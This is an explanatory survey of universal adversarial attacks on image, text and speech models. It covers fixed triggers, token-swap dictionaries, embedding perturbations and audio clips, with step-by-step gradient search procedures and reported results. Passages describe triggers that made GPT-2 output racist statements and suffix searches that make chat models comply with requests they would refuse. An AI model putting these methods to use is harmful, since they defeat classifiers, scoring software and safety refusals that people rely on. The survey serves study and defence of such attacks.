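# Universal adversarial attacks on language systems: how one fixed change to every input is learned and tested

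## What is a universal adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most attackers work out a new change for each input, such as a different set of word swaps for each email. In a universal adversarial attack, the attacker finds one change using a sample of inputs, then applies it unaltered to new inputs. Researchers first showed this on image classifiers in 2016, and have since done it to text classifiers, question-answering systems, speech recognisers and large language models. They call the change a perturbation, whether it consists of added words, replaced words or a list of numbers.

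Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model labelled 86.2% of the positive sentences correctly, but only 29.1% after the researchers put the same three words, "zoning tapping fiennes", in front of every one. Another three-word phrase cut accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers barred the search for these phrases from using any word in a sentiment lexicon, so it could not simply return obvious praise or criticism.

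An attack is adversarial only if the right answer stays the same after the change, and that condition is hard to enforce with text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on the same collection of reviews and reported results similar to the original. But the phrase they found for turning positive predictions negative consists of openly hostile words. It lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 91.0% to 8.6%, while writing "bad bad bad" in front, with no search, lowered it to 37.8%. A person who read those words before a glowing review might hesitate too, so a drop of that kind is weaker evidence of a fault in the model.

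### Losses, embeddings and gradients

The film-review model is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A program first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The rest of the model's computation is arithmetic on these vectors.

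A loss measures how far the model's output is from some desired output. For classifiers, it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired label. The loss is about 0.1 if the model puts 90% on that label and about 4.6 if it puts 1% there. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until the loss for the correct labels is low. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to lower the loss for a wrong label or raise it for the right one. The direction of the adjustment comes from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input rose a little. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way that the model now gets wrong, although its correct label has not changed.

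An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, which are needed to compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or only the most probable label.

### One change for one input, one change for all

Write x ⊕ d for the input x changed by the perturbation d, and ỹ for the wrong label the attacker wants. In an ordinary attack the attacker has one x in hand and solves

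$$\min_{d}\ \text{Loss}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(x \oplus d)\big).$$

The universal version, as Wallace and colleagues state it, asks for the d that does best on average:

$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\text{Loss}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(x \oplus d)\big)\Big].$$

Here 𝒯 stands for the whole source of inputs, for instance every positive film review that anyone might write. Nobody can compute an average over that, so the attacker collects N inputs and minimises the average over those instead:

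$$\min_{d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Loss}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(x_i \oplus d)\big).$$

These N inputs are the attack training set. They are distinct from the data the developers used to train the model, though attackers often draw both from the same collection. Because d may exploit quirks of those N inputs, only results on held-out inputs, which had no role in learning or choosing d, count as evidence of universality. Wallace and colleagues used the development portion of each film-review or inference dataset to search for attacks and the test portion to evaluate them.

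The formula has variants. An attacker who wants any error, rather than a particular label, maximises the loss for the correct label. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) worked without access to weights and scored each candidate phrase by the average probability of the wrong answer over ten documents. This is still the universal objective, but the quantity being averaged is slightly different.

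A low average loss and a high number of errors are related but separate goals. Suppose the phrase already makes the model label a positive review negative, with 60% probability. Raising that to 99% cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.01 but causes no additional error, so a search can waste effort on inputs that the model already gets wrong. Averaging also means that a shared d can never do better, in principle, than a separate best d for each input, because the minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums. How much worse a shared d does has to be measured, and the first measurements were surprising.

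### The origin in images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single faint pattern that would change a classifier's label for almost any photograph. An image of a given size is a list of numbers, so the perturbation v can be a list of the same length, which is added to an image x to give x + v. The researchers required that the size of v, ‖v‖, not exceed a limit ξ, and that the label of x + v differ from the label of x with probability at least 1 − δ for an image x drawn at random.

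They measured the pattern's size in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. They capped it at 10, compared with about 250 for a typical image in their test collection. The ℓ2 norm is the length of the whole vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They capped it at 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image. By either measure, the pattern is about 4% of the size of the picture, and people can barely see it.

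The algorithm builds v up from small corrections:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ from the attack training set. If xᵢ + v already gets a different label from xᵢ, skip it.
3. Otherwise compute the smallest extra vector Δvᵢ that pushes xᵢ + v over the boundary into some other label.
4. Add Δvᵢ to v. If the sum breaks the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector that respects the limit. This replacement is called projection.
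5. Keep making passes through the set until the share of fooled images exceeds 1 − δ.

Step 2 avoids the wasted effort described above, since an image that v already fools contributes nothing further. Step 3 is itself a small per-input attack, for which they used an existing approximate method. The result depends on the order of the images. Shuffling the set produced patterns that pointed in nearly unrelated directions but all met the requirements, so a network has many universal perturbations and the algorithm finds one of them.

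Their measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when v is added. This is a looser standard than a fall in accuracy, because an image that goes from one wrong label to another also counts as fooled. These are their results for six networks, using the pixel-by-pixel limit of 10. They learned each perturbation on 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

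| Network | Fooling rate, attack training set | Fooling rate, unseen images | Same perturbation on the other five networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

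The first two columns of figures hardly differ, so v reflects something general about each network and very little about the 10,000 images it was learned from. A perturbation learned from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images, even though GoogLeNet distinguishes 1,000 categories and at least half of them had no example among the 500.

Random patterns of the same size are much less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested them on CaffeNet at the ℓ2 limit of 2,000, and they fooled the model on 10% of unseen images, compared with about 85% for the learned pattern. The model also tended to give images with the learned pattern one of a handful of labels, which nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers proposed that the boundaries between labels run in similar directions around very different images, so adding the same pattern can move many of them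 across a boundary.

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes the original loop as slow to converge because it handles one image at a time. Newer methods that update v directly from the gradient over batches of images are simpler and stronger. One of them reached 95.0% on VGG-19, compared with 77.8% for the original. Attacks on text use much the same method, but they first have to adapt it because text is not a list of pixel values.

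### What becomes of the idea in text

Adding 3 to a pixel value makes the pixel slightly brighter. Text can't be adjusted this way because tokens are discrete, and no word lies a small step away from "film" in a chosen direction. An attacker therefore has to swap whole tokens.

Length is a further obstacle. Gao and Oates (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* that images can all have the same dimensions, but one review may have five words and the next fifty, so a vector of fixed length does not fit both. Text also has no good counterpart to the size limit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) observe in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* that the idea of imperceptible noise does not carry over to text, since adding or altering a single word, such as "not", can change what a sentence means.

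Researchers on text have replaced the numerical limit with other safeguards, which differ considerably in strength. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words. Liu and colleagues capped their phrases at 32 tokens and banned every word that names the subject of the question, so a phrase aimed at "is this text about sport?" cannot mention sport or teams. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the altered sentence still means the same. Researchers also differ in what they hold fixed across inputs.

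The most common universal attack adds the same sequence of tokens, called a **trigger**, to every text, usually at the front or the end. A trigger at the end is called a suffix. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) found that one word placed at the start of every input could cut a classifier's accuracy from 93% to 50%. Wallace and colleagues developed their version in parallel, using gradients to search for the tokens. A trigger can be added to any input because every text has a beginning and an end, but it tends to look odd. In *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*, Maimon (2022) compares text with images and notes that making the same addition to many different texts leaves them noticeably unnatural. Maimon instead learns one policy for choosing among meaning-preserving edits and applies it to every text.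 This attack is universal in a looser sense, because the policy stays fixed while the edits vary from text to text.

In a substitution dictionary attack, the attacker fixes a list of word pairs and replaces each listed word with its partner wherever it appears. *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (Raina and Gales, 2022) uses a dictionary with 14 entries to hide mistakes from software that assesses learners' English. The attack doesn't change a text that contains none of the 14 words.

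Ribeiro and colleagues use paraphrase rules of the form (a → c), which replace the first occurrence of the pattern a with c in every text that contains it. A pattern may include parts of speech, as in "What + noun → Which + noun". To find rules, they generated paraphrases by translating sentences into Portuguese and French and back, and kept the paraphrases that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. They generalised the differences between the originals and these paraphrases into candidate rules, and discarded any rule that failed to preserve meaning at least 90% of the time. A greedy algorithm then selected a small set of rules that covered many errors with little overlap, and people judged whether each rule exposed a real bug. The method needs only black-box access to the model.

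The surviving rules make harmless-looking changes, such as turning "What is" into "What's", "movie" into "film", or one question mark into two. Each rule flips about 1–4% of the predictions that a model had got right, which is far less than a trigger does, but the comparison is unfair for two reasons. Ordinary users might type the paraphrased sentences without meaning to attack anything. The percentages are also shares of all correct predictions, including those on texts that the rule doesn't change. Doubling the question mark flipped 3% in a reading-comprehension model, where nearly every question ends in a question mark. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% in a model that answers questions about pictures, but only some of those questions contain the word, so the change must flip a much larger share of the questions it alters. Raina and Gales avoid this problem by reporting their dictionary's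 results only for the samples it alters.

Because the rules are explicit, they can be applied to training data. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with the accepted rules and retrained the models. The error rate on inputs altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, while accuracy on unaltered inputs barely dropped.

**One vector for every embedding.** Gao and Oates stay closest to the image attack. Words cannot move by small steps but their embeddings can, so they learn a single vector δ and add it to the embedding of each token. A text with embeddings e₁, …, eₘ becomes e₁ + δ, …, eₘ + δ. The difficulty with length disappears, since a text of any length gets the same δ as many times as it has tokens. The objective is the one above in its untargeted form, with the size limit restored:

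$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Loss}(y_i,\, f(x_i + \delta)) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon,$$

where yᵢ is the correct label. They start from δ = 0, take a batch of texts, move δ a little way along the gradient, project it back inside the limit if it has grown too long, and repeat.

The target was BERT, a widely used language model, adapted to several classification tasks. With ε = 0.2, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 58.5% on film-review sentiment, and from 91.8% to 49.9% on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. Both tasks have two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. A random vector of the same length barely changed accuracy, which was 93.1% on the first task and 91.5% on the second. Accuracy does not fall evenly as ε increases. On the question task it was still 84.4% at ε = 0.15, so most of the drop came between 0.15 and 0.2.

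As with images, the attack needed little training data. A δ learned on a tenth of the sentiment data did about as well as one learned on nine tenths. A baseline that learned a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary should be at least as strong, since it includes the single vector as a special case, yet it left accuracy on the question task at 90.8%. Presumably most words occur too rarely for their own vectors to be trained well, whereas a shared δ is trained on every token in every text.

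The method's weakness is that someone typing text into a website cannot add δ to the embeddings. To turn the attack back into words, Gao and Oates find the real token nearest to each token's shifted embedding, then swap in that nearest token for the one token in each sentence that has moved furthest. They give examples but no success rate, and some of the examples are doubtful. In a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed" and the model's output changed to ungrammatical, which is correct. Gao and Oates acknowledge that low scores on this task may be expected, since the altered sentences are unlikely to be acceptable English.

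For audio, the fixed change can be a short clip played before the speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) learned a 0.64-second clip for each version of the speech recogniser Whisper. When the clip was played before unseen speech, the transcript was empty more than 97% of the time. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models that accept speech in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*.

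### What the attacker gains

A shared change is in principle a handicap, but an attacker may still want one because, once found, it can be used without gradients, queries or any contact with the target beyond the attack itself. Wallace and colleagues add that whoever finds a trigger can give it to anyone, including people who could never have found it themselves. In some settings no other kind of attack is possible. A candidate in a language exam cannot experiment on the marking software but, as Raina and Gales note, could buy a list of adversarial words from someone who has already learned one. Someone who wants to prevent live speech from being transcribed has to play an adversarial audio clip before the words are spoken.

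A universal suffix can take more queries to find than a suffix for a single document, but the attacker can then reuse it on other documents without further searching. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds on Jev, a commercial "typed decision model". A developer writes a question with fixed answer options, the application sends it along with some content, and the model returns a probability for each option and no text. The attacker controls only the content and appends a short suffix to it. Searching separately for each document, with up to 2,000 queries apiece, flipped 58 of 180 correct and confident decisions, or 32%. On emails, a search of that size took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. For each of nine datasets, the universal search tried up to 5,000 candidate suffixes on ten documents each. That is at most 50,000 queries per dataset, as many as 25 full single-document searches.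 The nine resulting suffixes, one per dataset, flipped the decisions on 114 of 264 held-out documents, or 43%, while a neutral note in the same place flipped none.

The universal attack can do better despite being more restricted because the principle concerns the best possible changes, and neither search had found those. The searches on single documents were still improving when they ran out of queries, and the universal search had a far larger total budget. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, the shared suffix flipped 63% of documents and the separate searches only 5%, a gap that would surely shrink with longer searches. The comparison does show that when an attacker's searches are limited, using one change for every input need not make the attack less effective.

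### Transfer to new inputs, models and tasks

"Universal" is now used for several properties, each of which needs its own evidence. Except for the last column of the table, the success rates above measure input transfer, which is how well the perturbation works on held-out inputs to the same model. Input transfer is the minimum requirement for a universal attack, since a perturbation without it works only on the attack training set.

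Model transfer means that a perturbation learned on one model also works on another. An attacker can therefore learn it on a surrogate, a model of their own, without white-box access to the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because of the model transfer shown in the last column of the table. That description is partly justified. A perturbation learned on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half the images. But the highest rates were between closely related networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and the perturbation learned on CaffeNet fooled CaffeNet on 93.3% of unseen images but each of those two on only 39.9%.

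Task transfer means that a perturbation learned on one task also works when the same model is given a different task. This is possible with general-purpose models, but not with a classic classifier, which has only one task built in. Whisper, for example, can translate speech as well as transcribe it, and Raina and colleagues found that a clip learned on transcription often silences translation too. Jev takes its question as part of the input, so every application built on it is a separate task for the same model. A suffix tuned against one application might therefore work on another that the attacker has never queried.

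Liu and colleagues tested this by applying each of their nine suffixes to 20 held-out documents from each of the other eight datasets. The most effective suffix came from full-length scientific papers, with a question about computer science. It flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets, where the questions were about topics such as sport in news stories or chemistry in patents. But across all 72 pairings of a suffix with a new dataset, the suffixes flipped an average of 18% of the documents, and only 11 pairings reached half or more. Each new dataset changed both the question and the kind of document, so the results do not separate the effect of a new task from that of new data. Every test ran on Jev, so the results also do not show whether the suffixes transfer to other models.

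## How do gradients find a trigger?

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a vocabulary of 17,356 words for one collection of film reviews. That vocabulary allows about five trillion three-word triggers, too many to try. Improving an existing trigger by trial and error also takes a lot of computation, because there are about 52,000 ways to replace one of its three words, and the attacker would have to run the model on a whole batch of texts to test each one. An attacker with white-box access can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of all 52,000 replacements at once, and then test only the few dozen that look best by running the model.

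### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) worked out this estimate in *HotFlip* for classifiers that read text one character at a time. They attacked each text separately. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a news story from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to that character. Replacing character a with character b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. The swap is therefore itself a vector, with −1 in one place and +1 in another. Since the gradient gives the rate at which the loss J changes with each entry, the estimated effect of the swap is a difference of two numbers:

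$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give these differences for every position and character. To get the exact effects, the attacker would need a separate forward pass for each possible swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search to make several changes in a row. After each change, the program keeps a fixed number of the best altered texts, called the beam, and computes a fresh gradient for each to find the next change. Making r changes with a beam of b takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible change exactly would multiply the forward passes by the length of the text and by the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, the attack made a news classifier choose a wrong topic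 with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. A greedy search, which keeps only one altered text at each step, did less well, particularly when the wrong answer had to have high confidence.

The same estimate works for words. A word's one-hot vector picks out one row of the embedding table, so by the chain rule the difference above becomes

$$\text{Loss}(e') \approx \text{Loss}(e) + (e' - e)\cdot g,$$

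where e is the embedding of the current word, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss at e. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. It treats the loss as a flat slope that continues unchanged all the way from e to e′.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried swapping words to fool a sentiment classifier. To preserve the meaning, they allowed only replacements with very similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They could fool the model on just 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger doesn't need this restriction because it leaves the original words unchanged.

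### The search, step by step

Wallace and colleagues turned the estimate into a universal search by applying it to added words and averaging the gradient over many texts:

1. Choose the length of the trigger. Longer triggers are more effective and shorter ones are harder to notice.
2. Fill it with a repeated word, such as "the the the".
3. Add the trigger to every text in a batch from the attack training set, and compute the loss for the wrong label the attacker wants.
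4. For each position in the trigger, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding there, averaged over the batch. This is g.
5. Score every word in the vocabulary by (e′ − e)·g, and shortlist the k words with the most negative scores for each position.
6. Go through the positions from left to right. At the first one, put each of the k candidates into the trigger, run the model on the batch, and record the actual loss. Keep the b triggers with the lowest loss. At the next position, try its k candidates in each of those b triggers, and cut the list back to b.
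7. Take a new batch and return to step 3, until the trigger stops improving.

Step 5 covers the whole vocabulary but takes little computation. The term e·g is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the ranking depends only on e′·g, which one matrix multiplication computes for all words. Wallace and colleagues found that this took less computation than a single forward pass through any of their models. Step 6 takes most of the computation. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues used k = 20 and b = 1, which means 60 tests for each pass over a three-word trigger.

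To see what the averaging does, suppose embeddings have two entries, the batch holds two inputs, and the current trigger word has the embedding (0, 0). Word A has the embedding (−1, 0.5) and word B has (0.3, 1). Since the current embedding is zero, the predicted change in loss is the dot product of the new word's embedding with the gradient.

| | Gradient | Predicted change with A | Predicted change with B |
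| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | (1.0, 0) | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Input 2 | (0, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | (0.5, −0.2) | −0.6 | −0.05 |

The attacker wants to lower the loss, and word A is the better choice for input 1 while word B is better for input 2. When the gradient is averaged over both inputs, the predicted change in loss is −0.6 for A and −0.05 for B, so A is the better choice overall. An attacker who had looked only at input 2 would have chosen B, which raises the loss on input 1.

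Averaging the gradients gives the same scores as averaging the predictions for each input, but inputs with longer gradients have more influence. Here, input 1 has more influence because its gradient is two and a half times as long. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the model gives the attacker's chosen label a higher probability. If the model already gives that label 99% for one text and 60% for another, the first text has roughly a fortieth of the second's influence, other things being equal. Texts on which the trigger already fools the model therefore contribute little to the average. Similarly, the image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues skips pictures on which the model is already fooled.

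Li and colleagues also point out that the gradient at a single text can be unreliable, because a neural network's output may change abruptly when its input changes only slightly. Averaging over a batch helps because a direction that lowers the loss on the whole batch is less likely to reflect a quirk of one text.

Wallace and colleagues also started the search from other points, including the word whose embedding is closest to the average of all embeddings and several random starting points. The final losses were similar. Many different triggers therefore work about equally well, as with the image patterns.

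### Adapting the search to other models and tasks

The attacker changes only the loss from task to task. For example, a reading-comprehension model answers a question by marking a stretch of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a fixed false answer inside the trigger and searched for the words around it. The loss was the sum of the cross-entropies for the start and end of the false answer.

The trigger search for GPT-2, a language model that continues a given text, used a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to a set of target texts, in this case racist statements. The search first used tweets in place of users' inputs, but thirty handwritten targets and no user inputs gave similar results. Researchers later applied gradient-guided token search to chat models, looking for suffixes that make the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

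Choosing tokens is also harder with some models. ELMo computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it, so it has no fixed table of word embeddings to rank. Wallace and colleagues attacked it at the character level, using characters' embeddings, which do not depend on context. GPT-2 splits words into pieces, and a new piece in the trigger can change how GPT-2 splits the text next to it. After each replacement, Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger back to text and split it again, which rarely made a difference with triggers of three to six pieces. Li and colleagues avoided the problem on BERT by allowing only whole words, which make up 76.6% of its vocabulary.

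An attacker can also remove unwanted candidates from the shortlist before testing the rest. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, ran the search against a model that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. Many of the triggers contained word fragments or special marker tokens, which look out of place in a contract. When the researchers excluded these fragments and markers from the search, the triggers became only slightly less effective.

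### Why the best candidates need a real test

The ranking in step 5 is a prediction, and a poor one over long distances. A gradient describes the slope at the current embedding, but the nearest real word may be far away, where the slope may be different. In the example above, word A lies 1.12 from the current word. Suppose the loss curves upwards, so that moving a distance r adds r²/2 to the predicted change in loss. For A that adds 0.625, which turns a predicted fall of 0.6 into a rise of 0.025.

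The formula also favours words with long embeddings, since doubling the length of e′ doubles its score e′·g, although the approximation becomes less reliable the further e′ is from the current word's embedding. The program computes the gradients for all positions with the old trigger in place, so once it replaces the first word, its estimates for the second are out of date. A forward pass with the candidate in place measures its actual effect, including any interaction with the other words.

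Wallace and colleagues searched for five-word triggers against a sentiment classifier with a beam of one, varying only the number of candidates, and found that testing more candidates greatly improved the results. Arockiaraj and colleagues ignored the gradient, drew candidates at random from the vocabulary, and chose among them by their measured loss. Their random search for three-word triggers cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91.0% to 11.3%, nearly as low as the 8.6% reached by the full gradient search. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where accuracy fell from 89.3% to 20.3% with the random search and to 9.3% with the gradient search.

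Those figures probably understate the gradient's value. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed openly positive and negative words, so a random draw had a good chance of including a strong one. Finding an effective trigger among neutral words should be harder. The researchers also measured accuracy on the development set. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the search's success comes from the tests, and that the gradient mainly reduces how many are needed.

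Whether a wider beam is worth the extra computation depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues found that it brought little or no improvement for classifiers but a substantial one for reading comprehension, where they used a beam of five. A likely reason is that the effect of each word in a reading-comprehension trigger depends on the others. The trigger must make one particular phrase look like the answer, and in their tests, shuffling the words around that phrase usually made the trigger less effective. A greedy search fixes the best first word before testing what could follow it, while a beam search keeps a few alternatives.

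### Taking a step and rounding to the nearest word

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati and colleagues use a method closer to the one for images. They start with a random sequence of words and add it to each text. For each text, they compute the gradient of the loss at every added word, move that word's embedding a step along the gradient, and replace the result with the nearest real word. This raises the loss for the correct label, but if the attacker wants a specific label, they step in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that label. The method is a form of projected gradient descent in which the only allowed points are the embeddings of real words.

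The step size is hard to choose. In the worked example, a step size of 1 moves the program from (0, 0) against the averaged gradient to (−0.5, 0.2). By ordinary distance, that point is 0.58 from word A but only 0.54 from the current word, so rounding returns the program to where it started. Small steps do not add up, because each one starts again from a real word. The step size must be above about 1.04 to reach A, but one that is far too large may overshoot into a region where the gradient is no longer informative.

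Behjati and colleagues measured nearness by the angle between vectors instead of the distance, and chose a step size of 1. This is far larger than is usual in ordinary training, where Li and colleagues, for instance, used 0.00005 for their classifiers. A five-word trigger learned this way lowered the accuracy of a four-topic news classifier from 93.4% to 25.8%, about the level of guessing, while five random words lowered it by only about 5%.

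Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this procedure with ordinary distance as the measure, but their ranking converged faster, and they used it for all their experiments. Arockiaraj and colleagues later compared the final triggers. Three-word triggers found by rounding left accuracy at 68.0% on positive reviews and 39.0% on negative ones, while those found by ranking and testing left it at 8.6% and 9.3%.

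The difference largely disappeared when the attack added only one word in natural language inference, a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Both methods found the same word, "mars", for making the model answer that a sentence follows when neither relation holds. Adding it cut accuracy from 88.1% to 1.4%. A crude search may be good enough here because a single added word has no other added words to interact with, and many single words fool these models anyway.

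### Mixing tokens before choosing them

Rounding to real words at every step discards small changes to the vectors. An attacker could instead adjust the vectors freely and round only at the end, but the vectors might then drift to values that don't correspond to any word. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) restrict the vectors to mixtures of real tokens.

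Their targets are small language models that act as classifiers. The prompt describes a task and ends with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is:", and the probabilities the model gives to the possible label words determine its decision. The suffix goes between the task and the fixed phrase. For each of its positions k, Soor and colleagues keep one adjustable number, called a logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. They convert these logits W into probabilities with the formula

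$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v} + z_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((W_{k,u} + z_{k,u})/\tau\big)}.$$

The z's are fresh random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. This noise makes the highest-scoring token a random choice that favors tokens with higher logits but sometimes picks others. The temperature τ controls how evenly the formula spreads probability across the tokens. At a low temperature, almost all of it goes to one token.

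The program then averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\delta_k = \sum_v P_{k,v}\, e_v.$$

This soft embedding takes the place of a real token's embedding in the model's input. Because this embedding varies smoothly with the logits, the program can improve the logits by ordinary gradient steps while the model's weights stay fixed. Each update uses 32 examples drawn from five tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and yes-or-no questions, so the search averages over tasks as well as texts.

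Without further rules, the search might put "yes" or "no" into the suffix. Soor and colleagues prevent this by setting the logits of all label words to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability. They do the same for control symbols and non-English characters.

The search tries to raise the loss for the correct label, with two adjustments. First, a label can appear in several spellings, such as "yes", "Yes." and "YES", and making only one of them improbable would achieve little. The loss therefore combines all the spellings. Second, a model may favour "yes" after "The answer is:" even when nobody has asked a question. To correct for this bias, they measure the probability of each spelling s after the bare phrase, p₀(s), as well as its probability after the full prompt with the suffix, p(s). Their calibrated loss works out as

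$$-\log \sum_{s} \frac{p(s)}{p_0(s)}.$$

The correction affects the search only by changing the relative weight of a label's spellings. If a label had only one spelling, the correction would subtract a constant from its loss, since p₀ does not depend on the suffix, and the best suffix would be the same. With several spellings, a rare one can count almost as much as a common one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 in context and 0.2 after the bare phrase, it contributes 3 to the sum, while a rare "YES", with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, contributes 2. The correction plainly matters for comparing the model's confidence in different labels, which Soor and colleagues report alongside accuracy.

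The training objective has two further terms. One rewards spread-out probabilities, so that the search does not settle on a token too early. The other can penalise improbable text. After training, the program drops the noise and takes the token with the highest logit at each position.

This final rounding can still change the suffix a great deal. Attackers normally lower the temperature until each mixture is nearly a single token, but Soor and colleagues lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and no noise, that raises the top token's share from 67% to 70%, whereas a temperature of 0.1 would raise it above 99.9%. Training can also move the logits apart, although the reward for spread-out probabilities works against that. A low loss for the soft suffix therefore does not guarantee a low loss for the tokens that replace it, so Soor and colleagues rightly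 measured accuracy with the real tokens.

Soor and colleagues report larger drops in accuracy from mixing tokens than from a baseline named after Wallace and colleagues. However, they describe that baseline as moving the embeddings along the gradient and then substituting the nearest tokens, which is closer to the method of Behjati and colleagues. The comparison therefore does not show whether mixing tokens beats the search that ranks candidates and tests them. Another of their baselines, which adjusts free vectors and rounds them to tokens at the end, often changed the model's confidence greatly without reliably lowering accuracy. Soor and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the trained vectors and the tokens that replaced them.

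### Doing without an attack training set

So far the attacker has needed suitable texts, such as positive film reviews. But companies often keep their training data private, so an attacker may have a model and none of the data. In *Finding the Cheat Code*, Parekh describes the question behind MINIMAL, a method he helped develop: could someone find a universal trigger using only the model?

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) find a trigger by running the word search twice. The first run synthesises texts called class impressions. It starts from a filler sequence such as "the the the" and replaces its words, using the same first-order ranking and a beam search, until the model assigns the sequence to a chosen class with high confidence. By varying the length and the starting words, they obtain several hundred impressions for each task. The second run uses the impressions of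 one class as the attack training set and searches for a trigger that makes the model assign them to another class. They then test that trigger on real texts.

The impressions look nothing like natural language. For positive film reviews, they are strings of words such as "energizes", "captivated" and "enthrall". For natural language inference, they are lists of unrelated words from which a reader could not infer the class. They still worked about as well as real data on the first two tasks in this table. The third task, paraphrase detection, is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

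| Task and original label | Real texts in the usual search | Synthesised texts | Accuracy without trigger | Trigger from real texts | Trigger from synthesised texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive | 900 | 300 | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Film reviews, negative | 900 | 300 | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Inference, "follows" | 9,000 | 400 | about 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Paraphrase detection, "same meaning" | 800 | 300 | 95% | not reported | 45% |
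| Paraphrase detection, "different meaning" | 800 | 300 | 80.9% | not reported | 61.6% |

The two searches often found the same words. Both returned "nobody" for inference. For positive reviews, the search on real texts returned "worthless endurance useless" and the search on impressions returned "useless endurance useless". Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, yet these triggers contain some. This does not affect the comparison between real and synthesised texts.

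The evidence from paraphrase detection is weaker. Singla and colleagues write that the triggers reduced accuracy by more than 70% for both classes, but their figures show falls of 50 and 19 percentage points. They also give no result for a trigger learned from real texts on this task, so we can't tell whether the attack was weaker because of the synthesised texts or because the model was harder to attack. The method removes the need for data but still requires access to the model, because both runs use its gradients.

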